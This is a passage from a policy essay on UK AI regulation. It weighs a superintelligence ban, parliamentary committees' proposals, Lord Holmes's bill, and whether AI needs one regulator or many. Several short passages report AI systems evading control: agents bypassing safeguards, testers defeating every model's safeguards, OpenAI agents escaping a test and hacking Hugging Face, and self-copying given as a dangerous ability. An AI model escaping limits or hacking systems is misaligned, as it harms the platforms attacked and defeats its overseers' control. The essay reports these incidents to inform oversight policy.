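Yampolskiy's argument applies even if superintelligence is unlikely. A regulator would never approve a medicine with a 5% chance of killing everyone, however useful it was. A signatory of a call for prohibition similarly argued, in a guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, that governments should prevent superintelligence instead of relying on companies to stop taking the risk. But nobody can measure the risk from superintelligence the way a drug trial measures side effects, and an overly broad ban could lead to deaths by delaying medical research.

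The AI Security Institute has since given its own warning in a letter to the prime minister dated 29 November, which Byrne (2026) quotes in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute believed, though it was highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". This warning deserves more weight than one professor's score out of ten, because the institute tests the most advanced models itself. It supports taking the committee's concern seriously, but it doesn't show whether a ban would work.

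### Defining and enforcing the ban

The committee's sentence could be read as prohibiting AGI only if it risks serious harm, which would make a safe AGI legal, or as giving AGI as an example of something that is always too dangerous. The difference matters for developers such as LawZero, which is trying to build a frontier system with certain guarantees of safety. LawZero could continue under the first reading if it convinced a regulator that the system was safe, but it might have to stop under the second.

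The reference to evading human control could also cover models that companies already sell. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that AI agents have bypassed safeguards. An American bill to ban superintelligence has had the same difficulty, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that even the bill's sponsors think existing systems have the prohibited traits.

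A definition can also be too narrow. In a Lords debate that January, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones described superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "across all domains". Mollick told the committee that AI's abilities are "jagged", meaning that AI is very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. A system that was excellent at hacking and designing viruses but very bad at writing jokes would not meet Lord Clement-Jones's definition. The committee's focus on harm is better in this respect.

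A ban on development is difficult to enforce because it has to apply before the system exists, but officials can only test whether a model evades control after someone has trained it. Yampolskiy suggested looking at the training data instead, since general superintelligence would need nearly all the data available, while a biology system might need only DNA. But ordinary foundation models, including the one that ranks the supermarket's applicants, also learn from extremely varied data, so this test would not distinguish them from the systems he fears. He accepted that checking the data was not a complete solution and would at best delay the problem.

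LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and having the AI Security Institute monitor only the most powerful systems. The law could identify these systems by the computing power developers use, which is easier to check than their intentions. But developers learn to get more from the same computing power, so officials would have to keep lowering the threshold. A more practical version of the ban might list dangerous abilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself to outside computers without permission, and require developers to test for them at intervals during training and stop training if any appear.

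A British ban would have some effect on its own, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But if a company in California or China built a system that nobody could control, banning its sale in Britain would not keep British people safe. So the ban makes most sense as a step towards an international agreement, which Yampolskiy and the signatories of the letter to Burnham also want.

### The Business Committee's ten gaps

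The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry with the dangers of the most capable AI models. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing, on 13 October, when former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that led them to leave. The committee immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

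Its report, *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, followed on 18 November. The table compares the report's ten gaps with the proposals in the human rights committee's summary and press release, and in Rijo's account.

| Gap found by the Business Committee | Would the human rights proposals fill it? |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Partly, through risk levels and bans whose details come later |
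| No legal power to get access to models | Partly, if companies had to give access to get approval |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Partly, for systems that need approval |
| Too little control over training, containment and companies' internal use of unreleased models | Partly, through due diligence during development and the ban on very powerful AI |
| No safety evidence required before release | Yes, for high-risk systems |
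| No mandatory incident reporting | No |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Yes |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No specific safeguards |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Partly, through new duties and sanctions |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No |

Two of the three missing measures, a duty to report incidents and protection for whistleblowers, would help the rejected applicant. If one employer discovered that the ranking software marked women down, a reporting duty would let the regulator warn every other customer. A whistleblower at the software firm might be the only person who knew that managers had ignored a bad test result. Serban had raised whistleblower protection with the human rights committee, saying he believed some already existed but might need to be reviewed.

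The remaining omission concerns "open-weight" models, which developers publish so that anyone can download and run them. A regulator can order the developer to stop distributing such a model, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was particularly concerned about Chinese open-weight models, because they are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released.

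The Business Committee thinks no single approach is enough and suggests that five may be necessary: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The second and third overlap heavily with the human rights committee's plan, so Parliament could combine the two committees' proposals in one bill. A combined bill would be longer and give opponents more to object to, but developers would not have to follow one set of tests for dangerous capabilities and an unrelated set for discrimination.

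Burnham has moved closer to the Business Committee's position than to the human rights committee's. On 30 November he set out four principles for an international discussion: human control, transparency about risks, independent verification of developers' safety measures, and AI for good. The transparency principle includes rapid incident reporting by developers. None of the four would entitle the applicant to know that software had ranked her, or to challenge the result.

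### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced an AI bill in 2023. It passed the Lords in May 2024, but the general election stopped it, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. Holmes argues in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* that voluntary principles, piecemeal laws and unclear routes to redress already fail job seekers, benefit claimants and transplant patients, among others.

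His bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. It would also put six principles into law, namely safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision) and inclusion. Unlike the human rights committee, he also covers copyright, and wants developers to get creators' consent and pay them for using their work.

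The bill is less strict on dangerous systems than the committee's plan, because it does not list banned uses or require prior approval. It could be stricter on ordinary businesses, because ministers would have to make regulations requiring every business that develops, deploys or uses AI to appoint a responsible AI officer and allow independent audits. A café that used a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours would have to follow these rules unless ministers made an exception, but it would probably have very few duties under the committee's plan.

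Holmes's bill might also fail to protect the job applicant. It requires suppliers of AI products and services to inform their customers and let them give or withhold consent, but the software firm's customer is the supermarket. The committee's transparency duty suits her better because it covers systems that significantly affect people, whether or not they are customers. Parliament could still use much of Holmes's text, which, unlike the committee's bill, already has clauses that lawyers can examine.

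### Objections to the bill

The strongest objection on cost is that companies might have to repeat the same work. Suppose 200 British firms build recruitment tools on five foundation models. If each firm has to investigate its underlying model for bias, there will be 200 investigations, most of them by people who can't see the training data. Only five would be needed if the developers investigated their own models and shared the results. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that regulating models as well as their uses can reduce the overall burden for similar reasons. The saving would be partial, because the 200 firms would still have to test their own products, and it would depend on developers giving honest and usable information.

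The committee wants the law to avoid "unjustified burdens" on businesses. Drayson, whose company had raised only £1 million, told the committee that regulation enables trust and is not an obstacle to innovation. He has a commercial interest in this view because his company markets itself as more responsible than its foreign competitors. He also preferred separate rules for different sectors to a single set, which is closer to the government's position than to the committee's.

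Vagueness is a problem throughout the plan. Companies could disagree about what counts as an "unacceptable" risk, an "inappropriate" use of biometric data or a "very powerful" system. The usual reply is that broad duties can work well if a regulator explains them. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and codes of practice set out what this means in particular industries. The duty is broad enough to cover machines that Parliament did not foresee in 1974.

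This reply is good for due diligence but much weaker for the bans. A company that misjudges its due diligence duty can usually improve its checks, but one that misjudges a ban may have to abandon its product. If breaking a ban were a crime, Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights would also require the offence to be clear enough for people to know in advance what is prohibited. Parliament should therefore define the banned practices in the Act itself, after the consultation, and use codes of practice for the rest.

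The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the best models come from American and Chinese firms "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". British law can still apply to what a foreign company does in Britain, but enforcing it may take years. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview AI more than £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year because it thought British data protection law did not cover the company's activities. A higher tribunal sided with the regulator on jurisdiction in October 2025, but more than three years after issuing the fine, the regulator had still not collected the money.

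Britain could refuse to approve ranking software for recruitment until the software firm showed that the product worked fairly, wherever the underlying model came from. It would not have to rely on fining a foreign developer. The software firm would have a reason to choose a foundation model whose developer shared its test results. If the firm used a Chinese open-weight model and the developer ignored its questions, the firm would have to do more of the testing itself or use another model.

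## One AI regulator or many

If Parliament required approval for the supermarket's ranking software, it would have to decide who would grant it. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and none oversees all of it. The committee wants a new regulator, but ministers prefer to rely on the existing ones, three of which explained their powers to the committee on 4 February 2026.

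### What the existing regulators can do

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has the widest reach of the three because it covers personal data in every industry, from the training of a model to its use in a phone app. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. William Malcolm, one of its executive directors, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the ICO was also gaining powers to compel witnesses and to make a company pay for a technical report by an outside expert. The ICO could use such a report to find out how the ranking firm had tested its product, instead of relying on the firm's own account.

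Companies planning some high-risk uses of personal data have to consult the ICO first, but Malcolm said the ICO had "no veto as such". He also accepted that foundation models raised open questions. For example, people have a right to have their data deleted, but a developer can't simply remove one person's data from a trained model, and may have to use a filter that stops the model repeating it instead.

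The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act in England, Wales and Scotland. If it suspected the supermarket of discriminating, it could open a formal investigation, demand the shortlisting figures that the rejected applicant can't get, and require a plan to fix the problem. It can't impose fines, and its powers under the Human Rights Act are weaker. It can also pay for a case, as it did for the Uber Eats courier. The Commission's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said the courier had struggled to resolve the problem without going to court, which he couldn't have afforded alone.

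Ofcom would have little to do with the ranking software, because its powers depend on the sector. Under the Online Safety Act it oversees about 150,000 services, mainly search engines, pornography sites, and social media and other sites where users interact. It can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue and ask a court to make internet providers block them. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, said in February that it had not yet tried blocking. Ofcom has no powers over what Breeze called the "upstream layer", where developers build their models.

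None of the three regulators can approve or refuse a new AI product. When Lord Alton asked whether anything fell between them, Breeze said that nothing immediately sprang to mind, then mentioned chatbots and image generators at the edge of Ofcom's remit. Sobel later asked who regulates software that infers people's emotions, and also asked about AI agents. Malcolm replied about the agents, and nobody named a regulator for the emotion-inferring software. Data protection law would probably cover most such software, but it is a bad sign that an MP had to ask and none of the three regulators answered.

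Separate regulators can also make conflicting demands on a company. Data protection law requires the ranking firm to collect no more personal data than it needs, but the firm can best check for discrimination if it knows the sex and race of the people it ranks. Malcolm acknowledged that the more a developer minimises data, the more bias it can sometimes create. A small firm needs one answer, but under the present arrangement it might have to ask two regulators.

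### Money and coordination

Computer Weekly reported that the regulators favoured a coordinating body over a single "super-regulator" and that their main constraint was resources. The transcript supports weaker versions of both claims. Breeze said only that if there were a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Stephenson wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly and help them work together before doing anything else. Malcolm didn't express a preference.

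Breeze and Malcolm described the pace of change as the main difficulty, and only Stephenson emphasised money. Breeze said Ofcom had the resources to keep up, with around 100 technology experts and 60 specialists in AI and machine learning.

In 2012 the government set the equality commission's budget at £17.1 million, then the minimum it needed to perform its legal functions. The budget has been frozen since, apart from a small rise she was expecting for the coming year, and she said this amounted to a 35% cut. On her figure, the commission would now need about £26 million to do what it could do with £17.1 million in 2012, and it has since taken on extra work on the gender pay gap. Ministers had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before the last spending review, but she said they never spoke to the commission.

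The shortage can limit scrutiny of facial recognition. Stephenson told the committee that Home Office tests of the algorithm used with the police national database had found false matches in up to 9.9% of searches for Black women, which is a serious error rate. Ellen Lefley had quoted only a ratio, probably from the same tests. The commission has the power to demand the data behind a system that seems to discriminate, but Stephenson said the problem was finding the staff to do it.

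Other MPs had raised the issue in May 2024, when the Commons science committee said that the £10 million the government had announced for regulators' work on AI was clearly insufficient. Shared equally among 13 regulators, it would have come to less than £800,000 each. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the committee's chair worried that regulators were "under-resourced compared to the finance that major developers can command". The committee also suggested a levy on the industry, Tech Monitor reported. A levy could fund either a new regulator or the existing ones, so the suggestion doesn't favour either approach.

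Ofcom, the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority already coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which dates from 2020 and shares expertise, advises innovators and runs joint projects. The equality commission is not a member, although it worked with the forum on one project about fairness in AI. Breeze thought that four members was "about right" because a larger group is harder to coordinate. That may be true, but it leaves the regulator responsible for discrimination outside the main forum for coordinating digital regulation, which ministers could fix without an AI Act.

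All three witnesses had an interest in whether a single AI regulator is created, since public bodies rarely recommend creating a rival or say they have too much money. Their evidence is most convincing where it goes against that interest, as when they described what they have no power to do.

### The body the committee wants

In its press release, the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes a single, independent, statutory oversight body. People could bring it concerns about AI, and it would monitor harms and risks, set codes of practice and transparency requirements, and punish wrongdoing. Rijo adds that the body could take systems off the market. Many who sent in evidence wanted something similar. ECNL, for example, asked for an independent agency that would continuously assess risks, guide developers and deployers, and involve the people affected.

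The contact point might make patterns across complaints easier to spot. Suppose 40 women with career breaks each complain about a job rejection, and the 15 employers involved all use the same ranking software. One woman's rejection proves almost nothing. If all 40 complaints reach the same office, someone there may notice what they have in common and ask the software firm for its test results. Probably nobody will do so if the complaints are split between the ICO, the equality commission and MPs.

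However, an ombudsman does more than provide a place to raise concerns, because an ombudsman decides individual complaints and can award money. The committee's press release does not mention one.

The press release also doesn't say whether the existing regulators would keep their powers over AI. Sobel's comment that a single regulator should "set policy" goes further than the rest of the proposal, since ministers normally do that. If the new body took over everything to do with AI, it would handle an automated decision made by a machine learning model, while the ICO would handle the same decision made by a spreadsheet. Companies would then argue about which they were using. If the ICO and the equality commission kept their powers, the supermarket would answer to three regulators instead of two, and the regulators would need clear rules on which of them goes first. The second arrangement seems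 better because it keeps existing expertise, but the new body would be closer to a coordinator with extra powers than to the "single AI regulator" Sobel described.

Parallel Parliament (2026) records a Lords debate that June in which a member of the last Conservative government opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to adopt common principles and balance those principles against their duties to support growth. AI could be an important source of growth, as he said, but some companies would also welcome a single point of contact. Malcolm said that firms testing products with the ICO complain that they must get answers from each regulator separately.

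### Whether AI is like a medicine

Baroness Chakrabarti argued for a dedicated AI regulator by comparing AI to the drug industry. Both, she said, are big business, employ many people, and can do enormous good or a lot of damage. "We would not dream of not having a medicines regulator," she told the three witnesses, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

Breeze thought the answer depended on what kind of technology AI is. When ChatGPT appeared, people compared AI to fire and electricity, which governments mostly leave to the regulators of the sectors where they do harm. With electricity, for example, one body supervises the energy companies, others check appliances and factories, and ordinary murder law applies to anyone who deliberately uses it to kill. Narayan made much the same point by comparing AI with the internet.

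A drug company asks for permission to sell a particular substance for a particular condition, and tests it by giving it to some patients and not to others and counting how many recover. A foundation model has no single intended use, and its developer can't run a trial of uses that nobody has thought of yet. A regulator therefore couldn't judge whether the model was "safe and effective" without first asking what it would be used for.

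The supermarket's software is much more like a drug. It has one purpose, the people it could harm are easy to identify, and a regulator could ask the firm to run several thousand CVs through it and compare the results for men and women. Chakrabarti's comparison is therefore a better argument for requiring approval of high-risk products than of foundation models.

Electricity is also an imperfect comparison, because the current from a socket is the same whatever people plug into it. A foundation model that tends to mark down women's CVs may carry that fault into hundreds of products, and a regulator that covers only one industry is badly placed to trace it to the model. The ICO can look at how a developer used personal data in training, but no regulator has a general duty to examine foundation models for discrimination. This gap is probably the strongest argument for giving someone new powers.

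Medicine divides regulation among several bodies, rather than giving it all to one as the committee's critics fear would happen with AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether a company can sell a drug. The General Medical Council deals with doctors who prescribe it badly, and the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals in England. Copying this for AI would mean having one body approve risky products and investigate models, while the ICO, the equality commission and others remained responsible for how employers and public bodies use them.

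### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, though it knows more about foundation models than any of the regulators. In a December 2025 answer recorded in Hansard, Narayan described its role as building "an evidence base" on the risks of AI. The government began the project in 2023 with £100 million, nearly six times the equality commission's annual budget. Computer Weekly reported that Rob Sherman of Meta called the institute "a global thought leader".

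Dame Chi Onwurah told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that, according to the institute's December 2025 report, its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried. The institute can only recommend improvements, whereas a regulator could require them before a system is released.

The institute also depends on developers for access to their models. Companies had agreed at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park to submit new models for testing, but by the following spring Politico had reported that the institute couldn't get some of them before release, according to Computer Weekly. Its access later improved, but in autumn 2026 the government had to work to keep it. Even when this arrangement works well, it is a weak basis for protecting the public because companies can end it whenever they like.

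The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Disclosure became a practical concern in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what companies had to report.

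In its press release, the Joint Committee on Human Rights objects to the institute's lack of statutory power but proposes no specific change. In the report's contents list, the institute has its own section among the proposals, after the section on the new regulator. This suggests that the committee did not simply want to merge the two.

A good reason to keep the institute separate from a regulator is that engineers may speak more freely to scientists who want to understand a model than to officials who might fine their employer. Aviation has a similar division. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why planes crash without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and can ground them. But the investigators don't need the airline's permission to examine the wreckage. Parliament could likewise give the institute a legal right to test models and leave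 punishment to the regulator.

Giving the institute more access would not be enough to protect the job applicant. Even if every laboratory gave the institute access, the equality commission still couldn't block the ranking software, and the institute still wouldn't check it for bias. Regulators' inability to test AI before release is a separate gap from the institute's voluntary status, although *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) presents the first as a result of the second.

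### What would settle the question

Complaints would be some of the best evidence for deciding between one AI regulator and many. The 13 regulators could record what happened to the next 1,000 complaints they received about AI. If many were about something that no regulator had the power to deal with, Parliament would need to create new powers. If many fell within a regulator's powers but nobody had time to investigate them, funding would help more than a new organisation. If many people gave up after being sent from one office to another, a single contact point would be the obvious answer. The hearings contain examples of the first two problems, such as chatbots outside the Online Safety Act and the equality commission's lack of staff, but these don't show which problem is most common. The count would miss anyone who never learned that software had been used to judge them.

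Single regulators in other fields have a mixed record. The most encouraging case is the Health and Safety Executive, which Parliament created in 1974 after an inquiry under Lord Robens complained of too many overlapping laws and inspectorates. That year 651 employees died in accidents at work in Britain. In recent years the figure has been below 150, even including the self-employed. The decline of mining and heavy industry explains part of the fall. Ministers have also since moved two of the executive's responsibilities to other regulators, rail safety in 2006 and nuclear safety in 2014.

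The Financial Services Authority replaced several financial regulators and failed to supervise Northern Rock properly before the bank collapsed in 2007. Parliament abolished it in 2013 and divided its work between two bodies. Three commissions merged in 2007 to form the equality commission. Being the only equality regulator did not protect it from cuts to its initial budget of about £70 million.

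Even the medicines regulator, the MHRA, has had serious failures. Baroness Cumberlege's 2020 review examined two drugs and a surgical mesh that had harmed thousands of women and children. It found that the health system had been slow to listen to patients who reported problems. She said the MHRA needed substantial revision, particularly in how it handled those reports. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it put all its effort into approving products and neglected later complaints.

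The Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017, supports the case for a single regulator. The public inquiry found that responsibility for building safety was spread across too many departments and organisations, and in 2024 it recommended a single construction regulator, which the government agreed to create. Construction is a narrower field than AI, so the same solution might not work for AI, but ministers have already accepted that dividing responsibility among many bodies can be dangerous.
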